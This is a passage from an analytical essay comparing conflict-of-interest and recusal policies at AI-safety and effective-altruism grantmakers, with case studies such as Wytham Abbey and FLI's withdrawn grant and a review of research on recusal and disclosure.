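The Science for Progress Initiative's procedure for suspected breaches is fair to the accused. The co-chairs explain their suspicion, hear the person's response and investigate further if necessary. If they conclude the person failed to disclose a conflict, they must inform J-PAL's executive committee. EA Funds also has penalties for breaches, up to removal, but its chair or executive director recommends them, so the case doesn't have to leave the organisation.

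An outside audit could cover the rest at a modest cost. An auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, draw a random sample of grants with reported conflicts, and check whether each file records a remedy and shows that staff followed it. If a tenth of the files had no such record, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. The auditor could then publish the number of failures without naming anyone. The audit wouldn't reveal unreported friendships, so the funder would also need a way for applicants and colleagues to report them. Open Philanthropy's summary mentions no outside audit of how it handles conflicts.

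### Wytham Abbey

In November 2021 Open Philanthropy committed money to help the Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF), a charity that included CEA, buy Wytham Abbey, a large historic house near Oxford, as a venue for workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy lists two grants totalling £17.3 million for buying, renovating and running the house. The programme officer who investigated the grant was also on EVF's board.

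The officer publicly confirmed and defended this dual role in late 2022, after the purchase became controversial. The officer said that large funders often serve on the boards of organisations they support, and that the role at EVF was unpaid. The officer had joined partly because the two positions would complement each other, including when investigating grants to EVF. Leaders of both organisations knew about the arrangement.

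There's a reasonable case for letting a grant officer who sits on a charity's board help investigate it. A board member hears about weak managers and late accounts that the charity might leave out of an application, and a funder giving it millions of pounds has good reason to want that information. Someone who joins the board partly to help with grantmaking may also be less attached to the charity than someone who was there for years before becoming a grantmaker. If Open Philanthropy had kept the officer out of the investigation, it would have lost much of the benefit of having the officer on the board.

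But the officer also owed loyalty to EVF, which presumably wanted the grant. Critics thought a colleague could easily have investigated instead. The officer could still have answered that colleague's questions, as Hewlett allows, so the decision-makers would still have had most of the inside knowledge.

Open Philanthropy's leaders could accept the conflict for the funder, and EVF's other trustees could accept it for the charity. For a grant this large, the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, should arguably have agreed too, but there is no public statement on whether they knew about the board seat beforehand. The grant page doesn't mention the seat. Privacy is a poor reason to omit it, because the names of UK company directors are already on a public register.

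Hewlett's stricter rules would have put the officer's dual role on record with the board, but they might well have let the officer recommend the grant. A Hewlett employee needs the president's permission in advance to serve on a grantee's board. Once the foundation has approved the seat under its guidelines, the ban on using personal influence for that grantee no longer applies. The employee must disclose the role again before recommending a grant, and the foundation's board must see the disclosure and record it in its minutes. Hewlett's separate rule on abstaining from decisions has no such exemption, so it isn't clear how much the employee could do after making the recommendation. The Gates Foundation also told staff to consider whether an employee had joined the other organisation at the foundation's request.

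A different Open Philanthropy employee later evaluated the project and recommended that funding stop and EVF sell the house. In a comment on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, this employee explained that the benefits of past events would comfortably have justified the running costs under the funding bar in force when the original grant was made. They didn't justify those costs under the stricter bar Open Philanthropy adopted after the crypto exchange FTX, a major source of funding for the field, collapsed in November 2022. This suggests that another investigator might also have approved the grant in 2021, but the evidence is weak because the comparison left out the cost of tying up so much money in a building, and the evaluator worked for the same funder.

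A second investigator might have been most useful in checking the cost estimate. The original officer had estimated the net cost in the low millions because EVF could resell the house. EVF completed the sale in November 2025 for £6 million, £11.3 million less than the two grants. Some of that difference paid for renovation and events, and the property market had weakened. Still, an investigator with no connection to the buyer might have asked harder questions about how easily a country estate would sell.

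Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time of the grant, later regretted not objecting to it. The reason he gave was the damage to the reputation of people uninvolved in the purchase. He didn't mention the board seat in the passage that commenters quoted under the announcement.

EVF did eventually face an outside check, though over different conflicts. The Charity Commission opened an inquiry in December 2022 because two trustees had roles at FTX's philanthropic arms, which had given EVF money. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that until October 2022, nearly a year after the Wytham commitment, trustees didn't have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined the board. EVF had also given them no formal training on conflicts. The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money. Because it had legal powers to demand documents from the trustees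 and others, it could both criticise the weak process and clear the trustees of acting against the charity's interests. Forum users arguing about Wytham Abbey had to rely on whatever the people involved chose to post.

### The Future of Life Institute's withdrawn offer

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and nuclear weapons. In August 2022 it wrote a letter of intent for a grant to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which shared its leadership with a small Swedish online newspaper. FLI rejected the proposal in November, after finding extremist material in the newspaper, and never paid any money. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, has a brother who had written for the newspaper.

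The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) five days after a Swedish website reported on the offer. The statement describes a seven-step process in which FLI tells the applicant at step four that it intends to make a grant, completes due diligence at step five and sends a binding agreement at step six. According to FLI, the proposal failed at step five, about a month before the website contacted it. FLI therefore argued that its due diligence had worked, though later than it should have. VICE World News reported that FLI blamed a failure of vetting.

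The letter was more definite than this account suggests. It confirmed that FLI had "approved" a grant of $100,000 and intended to transfer the money promptly once the foundation had registered. The applicant could reasonably have thought the decision was final.

FLI denied nepotism. Tegmark's brother had worked for free, and the proposal requested no money for him. Tegmark also wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the newspaper had never paid his brother. If so, there was no financial conflict. But someone may want a brother's newspaper to do well even if the brother writes for it unpaid, or may trust its editors more because he writes for them. FLI's statement doesn't address this kind of conflict.

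It's also unclear who could have waived it. FLI said its leadership made the final decisions, but didn't say whether Tegmark took part in the original approval or told his colleagues about his brother's articles. *Max Tegmark*, a copy of his Wikipedia biography, reports an allegation that he signed the letter of intent. FLI's statement neither confirmed nor denied this. If he did sign it, the board would have been the obvious body to approve his involvement beforehand, but there's no public record that it did.

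Rules based on lists of relatives might have missed this tie. Hewlett's definition of an affiliation covers spouses, partners, ancestors and descendants, but not siblings. NIH's definition of a close relative for reviewers from outside the government also leaves out siblings. Gates and the Science for Progress Initiative include them, but the initiative's automatic rule applies only if the relative is named on the application, and it isn't clear that Tegmark's brother was. The pub test or Hewlett's "skeptical viewer" would probably have caught it, since most people would question a president's institute funding a newspaper that publishes his brother.

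Even then, recusal might not have changed the first decision. FLI's initial screening classified the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment, and another reviewer with the same information might have agreed. A rule requiring outside review whenever a leader had a family tie would have been more likely to change it, because someone would have had to look more closely before FLI sent the letter. Finishing the due diligence before step four would also have prevented the letter, even without a rule on family ties.

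FLI promised to collect more information about unfamiliar applicants before moving them forward, and to use more internal review, with external review "in appropriate cases". It didn't specify whether those cases would include applicants connected to a relative of someone at FLI, or who would decide if the relative were the president's.

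## The same grant application under each policy

Suppose Tom, an independent researcher, asks for $80,000 to spend a year working on ways to detect deception in AI models. Maya evaluates grants for the funder and knows this subject better than any of her colleagues, though they could assess the application if they had to. She and Tom live in a six-person rented house. They get on well but aren't close friends, and neither has any connection to the landlord. (If Maya owned the house and charged Tom $1,000 a month, up to $12,000 of the grant could end up with her, which would be a financial conflict as well.)

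### A housemate applies

At Coefficient Giving, Maya first has to decide whether to report that she lives with Tom, since only the catch-all could cover housemates. She probably should, because Coefficient Giving asks investigators to err on the side of disclosure. The lawyers then recommend a remedy. If they consider the conflict mild, Maya could investigate the application, write the case for it and tell the approver about the conflict. If they consider it serious, a colleague could take over the investigation. Either way, the public would normally see only the grant.

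An independent review is a possible middle course, and Coefficient has enough AI safety staff that it could probably find a reviewer. But reviewing an $80,000 grant may take nearly as long as investigating it. Staff time isn't one of the three factors that determine the remedy, though someone very likely considers it.

Under the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft, Maya tells the other managers that she lives with Tom. Their six-person house falls just within the cutoff of about seven residents that Habryka considered, so Tom counts as a housemate. Maya then chooses whether to vote. If she votes and Tom gets the grant, the fund publishes that they live together. If she doesn't vote, their living arrangement generally stays private.

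This leaves a loophole, because Maya could apparently argue for Tom's project, skip the vote and avoid publication. One commenter on Habryka's draft suggested limiting the final discussion to managers who vote, which would close most of the loophole.

If the fund rejects Tom's application, it publishes nothing, and he may never learn what Maya told the others about him. Another commenter proposed sending rejected applicants a short write-up that included any conflict statement, which they could share or keep private.

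Under the interim EA Funds policy, Maya tells the fund's chair that she has a conflict, but doesn't have to explain it. By default, she stays out of the discussion and the vote, and loses access to the document where her colleagues evaluate Tom. Restricting access is particularly useful with housemates, because colleagues may not want to write that Tom is disorganised if Maya can read it. She can still comment on the application as an outside referee would. If Maya is the chair, she reports the conflict to the executive director and asks someone else to oversee the grant, such as the chair of another fund.

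The policy's example of a housemate involves the only person who knows the research area, whereas Maya is just the best of several possible judges, so the example doesn't quite settle her case. Whether the exception to recusal applies depends on how much worse her colleagues would do, which the chair and the executive director would have to decide. The public might not learn about any of this.

Tom has more to do before he can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* requires a nonprofit project to have charity status or a host that has it, and a company to be incorporated already. Tom would probably look for a host. In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, with Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity. A host creates another possible conflict, since Maya might sit on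 its board.

If Maya is a recommender in the round, she declares that she lives with Tom, and the other recommenders vote on whether this is a conflict. They probably decide that it is, since the 2021 group excluded a recommender over ties to Lightcone. Maya can then answer questions about Tom but can't give him money, assuming the 2021 rule still applies. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that SFF's core process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a new preliminary evaluation round, but doesn't specifically mention the conflict rule.

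Maya stepping aside could matter more for a grant of this size than for a larger one. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 figures, six of the eight recommendations between $70,000 and $90,000 came entirely from one track. Those projects may have had only one or two strong supporters, although the figures don't show how many people in a track contributed. If Tom gets the money, the public can see how much came from each track and which charity receives it, but not whether Maya stepped aside.

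### A partner, a sibling and a former colleague

If Tom is Maya's current partner, Coefficient's policy clearly requires her to list him. The lawyers seem very unlikely to let her investigate his application, but the public summary doesn't rule it out.

The 2020 draft bars Maya from voting on her boyfriend's application. But the fund generally doesn't publish recusals, so its donors could learn that she lives with an applicant but not that she is dating one. This has some logic, because she can vote only on her housemate's application. If she can still argue for her boyfriend's project, though, the undisclosed relationship may influence the decision more than the disclosed one.

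The interim policy treats a partner as an unusually serious conflict, so Maya's colleagues vote in the document she can't open. At SFF, the other recommenders again decide the outcome, but it would be strange if they let her fund her partner.

If Tom is her brother, the results are mostly the same. Coefficient's policy names family, and the 2020 draft requires recusal for close relatives. The interim policy doesn't name relatives, but its general definition almost certainly covers a brother. It's less clear whether that relationship counts as an unusually serious conflict, since the policy's examples are a partner and a best friend.

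A former colleague is the hardest case, and the result depends on who receives the money. Suppose Maya and Tom worked together at a research group that she left eight months ago. Under the draft policy of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which the 2020 draft supplements, the group still counts as Maya's own organisation for another four months. If the group applies for $80,000 to pay Tom's salary, she can't vote or argue for the grant, although she may provide neutral information. If Tom has left and applies by himself for the same amount to do the same research, that rule doesn't apply, and the 2020 draft lets Maya vote as long as she discloses any significant project they worked on together.

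This distinction makes some sense, because Maya may hope to return to the group or still feel loyal to it. But she could easily be more biased towards Tom than towards her old employer, especially if she left because she disliked the management.

At Coefficient, Maya would have to list her past employer, but she would have to list Tom only if he had been her mentor or mentee, or if she thought he fell under the catch-all. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* says lawyers could sometimes quickly rule out a conflict without a detailed evaluation. A colleague from another department would be a good candidate for this shortcut, but the current summary omits it.

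The interim EA Funds policy names close work relationships but sets no time limit for past ones, so Maya has to judge whether eight months is long enough. SFF's recommenders would have the same problem and could reasonably decide either way.

In the table, S marks a cell where the available text doesn't cover the tie or part of the outcome, and D marks one where somebody has discretion. "Full range" means anything from telling the approvers about the tie to recusing completely.

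| | Coefficient Giving | LTFF 2020 draft | EA Funds interim policy | SFF practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | Lawyers, manager and other approvers | Other managers | Chair, though not necessarily what kind of tie it is (D) | Other recommenders |
| Who decides the remedy | Lawyers (D) | The draft sets it, with some choices left to Maya (D) | Recusal is the default; chair and executive director consider exceptions (D) | Recommenders vote (D) |
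| Housemate | Not named (S); full range (D) | May speak, and may vote if she chooses (D) | No discussion or vote by default, but may answer questions (D) | Probably can't fund Tom, but may answer questions (S, D) |
| Current partner | Named; full range (D) | No vote; no rule on speaking (S) | Same as for a housemate, with a separate ballot (D) | Almost certainly can't fund Tom, but may answer questions (S, D) |
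| Sibling | Named as family; full range (D) | No vote; no rule on speaking (S) | Not named (S); probably the same as for a housemate (D) | Almost certainly can't fund Tom, but may answer questions (S, D) |
| Former colleague applying alone | Not named (S); full range (D) | May speak and vote | Past work ties not covered (S); recusal if the tie is close enough (D) | Could go either way (S, D) |
| Former colleague's group applying | Past employer named; full range (D) | No vote or advocacy, but may give neutral information | Past employers not covered (S); recusal if the ties are close enough (D) | Could go either way (S, D) |
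| What the public learns about the tie | Nothing by default (D) | The tie, if Maya votes and the grant goes ahead; only implied for a former colleague (S) | Nothing, unless Maya chooses to disclose it (D) | Nothing, unless Maya chooses to disclose it (S, D) |

In the five rows for particular ties, only the 2020 draft has unmarked cells, and it probably never took effect. Some discretion is sensible, since people who share a six-person house may be best friends or barely speak. But Tom couldn't tell from the published rules whether Maya, his housemate, would handle his application.

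He also couldn't send it to the Long-Term Future Fund any more. EA Funds expects its new Transformative AI Fund to make grants typically below $150,000, so his request would fit there. Another option is Lightcone Commons, where evaluators can recommend anyone. They also choose which of the platform's funders and other evaluators see their evaluations, so a funder who relied on Maya might be more likely than the public to learn about the house.

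### Where the approaches disagree

The first disagreement is about whether Tom's project, if it's good, would still get funded if Maya is recused. All four approaches leave some way for her knowledge to reach the people deciding, except possibly Coefficient's if it recuses her completely. Habryka expected little of that knowledge to get through on a part-time committee, while Vollmer thought a recused manager could pass it on and let the others vote. At SFF, one other enthusiastic recommender might be enough to get the project funded.

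They also disagree about what publication achieves. Suppose the fund announces that Maya voted to give her housemate $80,000. Habryka wanted donors to judge such grants for themselves, whereas Coefficient considers some such disclosures needlessly intrusive. One commenter on Habryka's draft compared Open Philanthropy to a private company whose few owners can ask for details, and the Long-Term Future Fund to a public company whose shareholders rely on what it publishes. On this view, different funders could reasonably have different rules, though neither kind is accountable to rejected applicants.

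The remaining disagreement is whether rules for individuals can address a funder's own ties to AI companies. Suppose Maya and Tom are strangers, and Tom wants the $80,000 to investigate safety failures at a frontier AI company in which the funder's main donor owns shares. If Maya owns shares too, she can step aside, but her replacement will still depend on the same donor. Coefficient Giving's conflict policy applies to its team members, and the Long-Term Future Fund's disclosures covered its managers. SFF's recommenders vote on each other's conflicts, but Tallinn can adjust the final grants.

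This could become more common, since Zvi Mowshowitz expects a lot of new philanthropic money from people able to sell shares in the Anthropic and OpenAI IPOs. Grantmakers could extend the individual rules to donors, for example by having them disclose their holdings and leave certain decisions to others. They could also let several funders decide separately. On *Lightcone Commons*, a donor with shares in the company could refuse to support Tom but couldn't block another funder's grant to him. This helps only if some of the other funders don't own the same shares.

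## Whether recusal loses good grants

When Maya recuses herself from Tom's application, the fund avoids her bias but may lose what she knows about his work. Habryka and Vollmer disagreed in 2020 about how serious that loss would be, and both argued mostly from general reasoning and their own experience. No AI safety funder seems to have published data that would settle the question, but researchers have studied similar problems on panels that award medical grants and academic posts.

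### Why stepping aside might kill a grant

Habryka worried that a part-time committee without its best-informed member would have to either reject a good project or approve it on trust. At the Long-Term Future Fund, most grants had one investigator, and the other managers provided only basic oversight. That investigator was the most likely to know the applicant, because people who see why a line of research matters tend to have friends and colleagues who work on it.

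Habryka thought colleagues might be able to absorb a recused manager's knowledge if an organisation's staff could spend hundreds of hours talking to each other, but the fund's managers didn't have that much time. In the cases he had seen, recused people stopped arguing for the grant, and the grant became much less likely to be made.

He also expected recusal to discourage managers and projects from working together. A project that worked with a manager would lose its best-informed judge, and the manager could no longer fund a project they were excited about. If a few grants do most of a fund's good, as hits-based giving assumes, losing even a small number of grants could greatly reduce the fund's impact. Donors would hardly notice, because they never see the good projects that a fund turns down.

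The argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on Habryka's claim that he had never seen a group handle recusals well. He had probably seen only a few groups try. At SFF, other recommenders often made up for a recusal, though apparently not fully in Lightcone's case.

### What colleagues can do without the vote

Vollmer replied that a recused manager can still supply information and the others can investigate. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter on Habryka's draft, compared this to hiring, where an employee can recommend a friend and let someone else do the interview. He added that friends would feel less awkward around a manager who wasn't judging them. The comparison works if several people could do the interview, which Habryka doubted.

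Larks, a forum user, thought the draft policy's version of recusal was too weak. A recused US Supreme Court justice takes no part in the debate or the vote, but a fund manager could apparently give up the vote and still determine the result. Larks wrote that the policy would then have achieved nothing, and wanted the other managers to research the application themselves.

This would solve the problem of voting on trust, but it takes time that the managers didn't have. A fund could pay an outside specialist to do some of the work. If the specialist charged $1,000 to review an application for $50,000, the review would cost 2% of the grant. It would be harder to find a specialist who doesn't also know the applicant, because the field is small.

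Others disagreed about whether managers need to recuse themselves at all. One commenter couldn't imagine voting objectively on a housemate or close friend. Another replied that many chief executives decide sensibly whether to fire good friends or people they have lived with. But a chief executive who keeps a bad employee has to deal with the results, while a grantmaker who funds a friend's weak project may never find out that it was weak.

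*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) models an expert who advises a committee but doesn't make the decision, much like a recused manager who answers questions. The expert is better informed about projects in her own area, but she also gets a personal benefit, *B*, whenever the committee funds one. The committee wants to hear about projects whose expected quality is above *U*, the value it could get by spending the money elsewhere, but the expert recommends everything above *U* − *B*.

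Suppose project quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the expert can see it perfectly, and *U* is 6. If *B* is 1, she recommends everything above 5. Those projects average 7.5, so the committee should follow her advice, even though it will fund some projects between 5 and 6 by mistake. If *B* is 5, she recommends everything above 1. The average is then only 5.5, so the committee should ignore her, and it funds nothing in her area, not even the best projects. In this example, her advice stops being useful when *B* exceeds 4.

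Both of Habryka's outcomes occur in the model. Colleagues approve projects on trust when they think the expert's bias is small, and reject good projects when they think it is large. Barring the expert from voting would change neither outcome, because she already has no vote in the model. The committee does better only if it learns about the project in some other way, which supports Larks's demand for independent research.

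Negative advice may also have more effect than positive advice. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects and saw scores from other evaluators. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. If fund managers behave the same way, a recused rival's criticism could hurt an applicant more than a recused friend's praise would help. But a recused manager can give reasons as well as a score, so the effect may be different on a real committee.

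### Better information or favouritism

Connected applicants can do better because evaluators who know their work can judge it more accurately, or because evaluators favour them. Better information should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, while favouritism helps both. Either could give connected applicants a higher success rate, so a study needs a separate measure of quality to distinguish the two explanations.

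Li had such a measure for 93,558 applications to NIH between 1992 and 2005 for its main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average. Applicants have usually done much of the research already, so they often publish it even if NIH turns them down. Li searched for papers on the same topic as the application that the applicant published around the time of the review, no later than a year afterwards, and counted how often other scientists cited them.

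Li treated an applicant as connected to a reviewer who had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so comparing connected and unconnected applicants would have been misleading. She instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent panel members. Permanent members had similar scientific records to temporary ones but more influence over the result.

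In Li's 2013 draft, each additional connected permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, so a 20% chance would become about 20.6%. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) gives Li's published figure as 2.2%. Reviewers favoured work in their own area regardless of quality, but they were also better at judging it. In the draft, the correlation between quality and funding was more than 50% higher for applicants connected to at least one permanent member.

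Li estimated that NIH would have funded slightly worse research if it had treated applicants connected to reviewers as unconnected. *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the final paper, puts the loss in quality at around 3%. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

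Li's result is the best evidence for Habryka's side, but it covers only intellectual ties, because NIH already barred reviewers from discussing or scoring applications from their co-authors, advisers and colleagues. It suggests that Maya should vote if her only tie to Tom is that she cites his papers, but it provides little evidence on whether she should vote if they live together.

Sweden's Medical Research Council also barred reviewers from scoring applicants they had ties to, yet applicants with such ties still did unusually well. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, studied 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships in 1995, after a court ordered the council to release the scores. Five reviewers normally rated each applicant from 0 to 4 on competence, methods and relevance.

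The remaining reviewers gave connected applicants 0.22 more points for competence than unconnected applicants of the same sex with similar publications. An unconnected applicant needed the equivalent of about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up the difference. The council multiplied the three ratings, so the bonus would have raised the final score of an applicant with a typical competence score by around 9%.

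Wennerås and Wold concluded that the "neutral" reviewers were favouring their colleague's associates. If so, connected applicants gained an advantage despite recusal, whereas Habryka feared that recusal would put them at a disadvantage. But the study can't rule out that better information about these applicants explains the advantage. Only about 14 applicants had a tie, and they may have had strengths that didn't show up in their publications. The study also didn't test what would have happened if the connected reviewers had voted, so recusal may still have reduced the advantage.

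Spain's national exams for professorships from 2002 to 2006 provide evidence on what happens when evaluators rarely recuse themselves. Officials drew the seven members of each exam committee by lottery. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012) found that 832 professors were drawn to evaluate their own PhD students and only 22 withdrew. The lottery made it possible to compare candidates who had the same chance of getting a connected evaluator, only some of whom got one. The study covered 967 exams, and about 11% of candidates passed.

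| Tie to a committee member | Increase in the chance of promotion | Research record of those promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 78% | Worse before and after the exam |
| Colleague from the same university | 35% | Worse before and after the exam |
| Weak tie, such as having sat on the candidate's thesis committee | 19% | Better over the next five years |

The comparison in the last column is with other promoted candidates. For close ties, favouritism seems to have mattered more than information. A thesis adviser might know things that publications wouldn't show, such as that a candidate is an excellent teacher or a helpful colleague, but Zinovyeva and Bagues doubted that this could explain such a large advantage. Information seems to have mattered more for weak ties, especially in exams for associate professorships, where candidates had shorter records. The final paper,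 *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015), draws the same distinction but says only that weak ties "may" improve selection.

Close ties also mattered under a different system in Italy. *An assessment of the first "scientific accreditation" for university appointments in Italy* (2018) found that professional ties between candidates and evaluators had a significant effect in most fields. That finding alone can't show whether the evaluators were biased or well informed.

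The Spanish results are some evidence against the rule in Habryka's 2020 draft that let a manager vote on someone they had worked with on a significant project. Co-authors have a similar tie, and they were in the group with the largest advantage and the weaker later records. The results fit better with the practice Linch described, in which grantmakers usually recuse themselves for close ties but not for weaker ones. They also make Habryka's point about incentives less worrying, because if recusal encourages grantmakers to know many applicants slightly instead of a few very well, the fund may get better information with less bias.

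### From large panels to small funds

The average NIH meeting in Li's study had about 30 reviewers, and up to three of them assessed each application beforehand. If one reviewer stepped aside, the panel would usually still have others who understood the field. At the Long-Term Future Fund, Habryka expected that requiring recusal for friendships would very often leave only one manager able to vote. A small fund could therefore easily lose more good grants to recusal than one would estimate from the NIH figures.

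But favouritism can also do more harm in a small fund. NIH averaged the scores of everyone on the panel, which dilutes one person's bias, while a single enthusiastic investigator has much more influence over a small grant. In Spain, close ties were more common in small disciplines and gave candidates a bigger advantage there. AI safety is a small field, so any adjustment to Li's result should account for the greater harm from favouritism as well as the loss of expertise.

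A senior biologist can show a panel nearly finished research, whereas someone asking for $40,000 to try AI safety research may have published nothing. Knowing the applicant personally is probably more useful in the second case, as it was for weak ties in the associate professor exams. A former workshop instructor might know enough to judge the applicant and have much less reason than a close friend to be generous.

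Whether recusal loses good grants depends on how much the manager's colleagues can find out about the projects. Suppose 20 applicants have ties to the one manager who understands their subject. Eight of their projects are worth 10 points each and the rest are worth 1. The money for any one grant would produce 4 points if spent elsewhere. If the manager votes, the fund supports all eight good projects and four weak ones, for a net gain of 36 points. If the manager steps aside and the others fund five good projects and one weak one, the net gain is 27. With one weak grant, they would need to find at least seven of the good projects for recusal to give a better result, a net gain of 39.

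Now suppose one of the eight good projects is worth 200 points. Colleagues who find seven of the eight have a one-in-eight chance of missing the best one, and that expected loss is large enough to make the manager's vote worth keeping. This is why people who believe in hits-based giving worry about recusal. But the example assumes that the manager recognises every good project, and someone with a strong bias towards friends may be worse at this than they think.

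The same recusal policy can therefore do much more harm at one funder than at another. Coefficient and SFF can often turn to someone else who understands a project, but the Transformative AI Fund's small team is closer to the situation Habryka described. That fund has the strongest case for exceptions to recusal and the most to gain from paying outside reviewers.

### Data that could settle the question

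A funder could measure what recusal loses by asking managers to record a sealed vote before they step aside, to be opened only after the decision is final. If recused managers would have funded 40 projects and their colleagues approved 37 of them, recusal lost very little. If the colleagues approved only 15, Habryka was right that recusal prevents grants. The funder could then follow the other 25 projects to see whether they were any good, since some would find money elsewhere and some applicants would do part of the work anyway, as Li's did.

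A funder could ask reviewers who don't know about the ties to score the results of the projects it funded after two years. It could then publish average scores by type of tie and by remedy, including grants where a conflicted manager voted. It would need to separate close friends and collaborators from acquaintances, because the Spanish results went in opposite directions for close and weak ties.

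However, if a fund's friends are unusually talented, their projects may do better on average even if the fund also accepts some of their bad ones. Comparing only the grants that barely got approved would be more informative, because a lower standard for friends should show up there. A better test would copy the Spanish lottery. For mild ties, the fund could decide at random whether the manager votes or steps aside, then compare the results of the two groups, including the later work of rejected applicants. It shouldn't do this for partners or relatives, where the case for recusal is already strong enough.

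A small fund would have too few conflicted grants to detect a small difference in success rates. If about 13% of the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly 820 grants involved a conflict, the same share as had a disclosure in the 2017 table of Open Philanthropy grants, about 107 would be conflicted. With a typical success rate of 25%, conflicted and other grants would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for the fund to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison might reveal serious favouritism, but it would miss an effect as small as the one at NIH. It would also reveal almost nothing about rare hits, since the conflicted grants might include only one or two.

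Several funders could pool their records to get a larger sample. This would also protect privacy by making it harder for readers to guess which grants went to friends of people at the funders.

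## Whether publishing relationships protects donors

A study of past grants would take years, and until someone does one, a donor who suspects that a fund favours its managers' friends has little evidence except what the fund publishes. Under Habryka's 2020 draft, donors would judge published ties themselves, whereas Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing most ties in 2017. People disagree about how much privacy to give up for disclosure and about whether donors would do anything useful with the information.

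### Donors who can't ask

Small donors to the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't question its managers privately the way Moskovitz can question Coefficient's staff, and a part-time committee couldn't have answered hundreds of such questions. This point was made in the comments on Habryka's draft, through a comparison with private and public companies.

By this argument, a fund that advises one donor owes the public less disclosure than a fund that raises money from the public. SFF could have used the same defence in 2025, when Tallinn was its only funder. The argument seems right when only the donor's own money is at stake. If Moskovitz knows about a friendship and doesn't mind, an outsider who has given nothing has a weak claim to hear about it. But some donors may support a charity because Coefficient does. They depend on Coefficient's impartiality too, and they can't ask about it.

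### Naming the awkward ties

One commenter on the draft said a conservative donor who read the fine print might be put off by the word "metamour", the mention of drug use and the repeated mentions of sexual relationships. Habryka replied that a useful policy has to name the things that cause conflicts. He said that more than half of the conflicts he knew of that had led to abuses of power came from romantic relationships, and that the institutions' general policies had done basically nothing about them. Readers can't check this claim because most of the cases were at least partly confidential, but it fits the gap Kaufman later noticed in Rethink Priorities' staff policy.

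Another commenter thought the detail could mislead donors, because other funds may have the same ties but call them "important social relationships". A donor comparing the policies might conclude that this is the fund where managers take psychedelics with grantees, without learning which fund is safer. A further objection was that the draft resembled a CV that includes the applicant's sexual history. Such a CV is more open than most, but an employer could reasonably worry about the applicant's judgement.

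Habryka thought a lot of professional language serves to limit accountability. He suspected that a fund with a vague policy, or none, escapes criticism that a detailed policy would attract. He preferred having a few very keen donors to having broad, mild approval.

Much of this argument is about the text of the policy rather than about publishing anyone's ties. A fund can have explicit rules on partners, former partners and housemates without naming a couple. Commenters also suggested keeping the official policy short and putting the examples in a separate forum post. Habryka thought this was reasonable but still wanted the official policy to be fairly concrete.

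### What it costs the people named

If a manager had dated an applicant for three weeks and voted for their grant years later, the draft required publication of the relationship. One commenter doubted that information about past relationships should ever become public, because applicants might not apply, or might feel pressured to reveal something to get a grant and later regret it. Habryka replied that automatic recusal over such relationships would create worse pressures, and that not disclosing them also seemed bad.

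The applicant is in the weaker position because only the manager could avoid publication by not voting. Nobody seems to have measured how many applicants a publication rule would deter.

An exact threshold also makes the absence of a disclosure informative. If a fund discloses every friendship above a fixed number of hours a month, a grantee whose write-up has no disclosure can infer that the manager puts their friendship below that line. A commenter worried that managers would send "all sorts of weird signals" about which friends mattered to them. Donors want to be able to make the same inference, because a missing disclosure reassures them only if they know what it rules out. A fund therefore can't spare its managers the embarrassment without making missing disclosures less useful to donors.

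### Coin jars and house prices

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire is an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which Cain describes in detail in a dissertation of the same name. It involved 147 students, some of whom guessed the value of the coins in six jars while the rest advised them. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Guessers saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

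Guessers estimated how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one version, a note under the advice disclosed this conflict to the guesser.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
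| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates when their conflict was hidden and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Guessers discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more after disclosure, while the advice had gone up by $4. The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right by luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars, and individual guesses were further off. The fall in guessers' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

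Advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest, either because they expect the listener to discount what they say or because they feel the warning frees them to do so. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied both explanations.

A second experiment in the dissertation used 261 people and four houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. A later replication also found that disclosure made advice more biased. It found little or no effect on the guesses, but across the two studies combined, disclosure left guessers financially worse off.

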